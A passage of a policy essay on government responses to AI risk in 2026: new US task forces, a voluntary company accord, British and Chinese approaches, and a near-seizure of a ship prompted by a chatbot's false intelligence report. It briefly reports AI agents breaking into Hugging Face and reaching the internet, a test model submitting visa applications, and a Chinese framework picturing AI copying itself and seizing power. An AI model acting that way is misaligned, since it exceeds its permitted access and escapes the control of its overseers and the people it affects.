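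The force nevertheless took its first action against an American company's model. A State Department spokesman said a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications, and the force told AI companies to report and correct any rogue behaviour at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

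The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control now appeared on an official list beside dangers that security agencies already handled. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the charter asks for better responses to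 incidents under existing government powers.

The Justice Department gave prosecutors a narrower task. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the task force that the department announced on 5 November. The founding memorandum names misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The department can investigate and charge such people, and it might find that a careless developer had broken a law. It can't prosecute a model.

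CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. This wording fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face, and AI safety researchers would recognise it. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

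The American government responded more confidently to a threat to its secrets than to misaligned AI. AI companies had made discoveries that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private. *AI #197*, a weekly review by the commentator thezvi, reports that the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement, and that the government joined large technology companies in urging a rapid change to stronger methods. Officials judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". These agencies had code specialists and decades of practice at judging such weaknesses, while no American agency had comparable experience with misaligned AI.

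| How officials see AI | Money and staff | Authority | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A capability to win with | Contracts of up to $200 million each; up to two million weekly users of GenAI.mil | Orders from the president and the defence secretary | Contract terms that allow any lawful use |
| A source of weapons misuse | Classified testing under the 2024 memorandum; a Justice Department task force | Criminal law and control over foreign access | Prosecution, and limits on who may use some models |
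| Something that could escape control | Up to $10 million for a testing institute in 2024; auditors whom companies pay | The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports | A voluntary accord with dates but no announced penalties |

### Security analysts' own reasons

Many security analysts who are alarmed about AI don't base their concern on the prospect of superintelligence. Richard Danzig, whose report *Technology Roulette* helped justify Open Philanthropy's grant for CSET, told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that he was sceptical of the idea of artificial general intelligence. He called AI "spiky" because it improves quickly at some things and slowly at others, and he didn't expect a single system to arrive like the Messiah and displace everything else. He thought officials were using that expectation as an excuse to put off difficult changes.

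His example was the United States after it acquired the nuclear bomb. Some people thought the country no longer needed strong conventional forces, then found that it needed them for every conflict too small for a nuclear threat. He feared that a Pentagon waiting for superintelligence would neglect AI that can already find flaws in software. Whoever gets this ability first can repair their own systems, or plant hidden weaknesses in a rival's systems to deter an attack, but the advantage soon disappears.

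Danzig compared the change he expects from AI to Europe's passage from feudalism to capitalism, compressed from two centuries into perhaps less than a decade. In *Technology Roulette* he had warned that officials confuse superiority with security, but in 2025 he advised moving faster. The two positions are compatible if the faster work is defensive. Planting weaknesses in a rival's software is harder to reconcile with his earlier warning about arms races.

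Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, saw the Hugging Face break-in as a management failure. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), she wrote that one person had turned down the models' safety limits, another had designed the test environment, and another had given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She argued that somebody could have reviewed and prevented each of these decisions. She wanted stronger federal oversight and accused company heads of warning about extinction while speeding up AI development.

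Many effective altruists would welcome Siskind's conclusion, but she reached it by assigning blame. If she is right, competent supervision could have prevented the breach. Researchers who worry about misalignment would agree about this case, but they expect more capable systems to find ways out that no supervisor thought of.

The incident that troubled defence reporters most had happened in the spring, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a report had gone round the American armed forces saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the sequence of events:

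1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

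One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN relied on unnamed people, could not establish what the ship was carrying, and got no comment from the Pentagon. The account's details are plausible, particularly the use of AI for formatting. Petrov knew that his warning came from a new machine, but a commander who reads a document in the usual format assumes that trained people have checked it. In this case, the formatting removed the clues that might have made a reader doubt the report.

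CNN considered this a more immediate danger than AI going out of control, because people were making major decisions based on false information. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly argues that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by worsening people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis.

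Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that nobody has explained how a language model could end humanity, and says that the ship incident could have led to human extinction. But his own scenario also requires several uncertain steps: a boarding that turns violent, a war that becomes nuclear, and a nuclear war that leaves no survivors. Nuclear specialists give the last a low probability. He is more convincing when he says that the false report got less attention than the escaped agents, even though armed people had acted on it.

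In this case, people let a chatbot make a judgement they should have made themselves. The chatbot had no aims of its own, and people could still switch it off. A false missile warning raises the same kind of worry, so defence analysts could recognise the problem without reading anything by effective altruists. The case also raises a difficulty for Hegseth's strategy, which would give similar tools to everyone in the department.

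### Britain, China and the Security Council

The British government took up the argument about loss of control earlier than the United States government did. In 2023 it set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. One of the institute's leaders, Jade Leung, had helped build the Centre for the Governance of AI, an offshoot of Bostrom's institute. At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as risks but required no specific action.

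In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or free speech. These priorities emphasised misuse, but in July 2025 the institute also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners in Canada and in industry. British officials seem to have adopted a security label that suited the political climate while still paying for some of the work that effective altruists had wanted. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

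In China, the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, has warned the public mostly about spies, leaked secrets and false information. In August 2025 it explained how people could corrupt an AI system by adding false material to its training data. The ministry protects the Communist Party's rule as well as the country, so an AI system that spreads unwelcome claims counts as a security problem in itself.

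Another Chinese state body, the cybersecurity standards committee, has written more about loss of control. The framework it published in September 2024 includes the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people, which is very close to what Bostrom feared. It is difficult to say whether the committee's experts took this idea from Western writing or from Chinese scientists who had reached the same view. The framework gave no one the power to stop a project.

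U.S. and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and it could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems. But on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

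Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and warned that humanity might lose control of AI if development kept moving faster than safety work. The council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, when Jack Clark of Anthropic was among the speakers. People who worry about misalignment have now addressed the highest body in international security several times, but they spoke as guests, and both the United States and China can veto any action the council might take in response.

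### Where officials' worries came from

If American officials had accepted effective altruists' argument, some should have been willing to give up speed or advantage to reduce the chance of losing control of AI. By early December 2026 the administration had given up neither. OpenAI had paused some of its training, but no American agency had ordered a company to stop. Officials who announced the accord and the Super Intelligence Force did not cite human extinction or future generations as reasons for them. The president, who appointed the force's leaders, had rejected the concern about extinction outright.

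Officials readily accepted the risk of AI misuse, but they had little need for effective altruists to explain it, because states had planned against biological weapons and hackers for decades. Governments could extend existing laws, agencies and export controls to cover AI. Biden's memorandum offers the best case that effective altruists had some influence even on misuse policy, because people from the AI companies and from Open Philanthropy's network had been working in and around the government that produced it. They may have helped decide which tests came first.

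The sequence of events in 2026 suggests that incidents did the most to put loss of control on Washington's agenda. Trump's officials had read years of warnings without acting on them. After agents broke into a company and a model sent applications to the State Department, the administration demanded reports of rogue behaviour within days. Security institutions often learn from incidents. Bomb designers, for example, learned more about their own errors from the Castle Bravo test than they would have from a theoretical argument.

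But officials could have classed the Hugging Face breach as ordinary hacking, or as negligence, as Siskind did. When the White House wrote of monitoring the "alignment" of models, it used a concept that AI safety researchers had developed and that Anthropic and OpenAI had brought to the discussions. METR, which grew out of the same field, supplied much of the account of what the agents had done. Effective altruists and their allies had given people a way to describe the event before it happened, and this may be their largest influence on an administration that disliked them.

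Ben Buchanan, who helped shape Biden's policy and now teaches at Johns Hopkins, told Sanger and Volz that AI was raising urgent questions about "biological risks and loss of control". Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, had also named these two dangers together. The science advisers' report will give an early indication of whether officials who came to these dangers through break-ins and visa forms treat them as equally serious.
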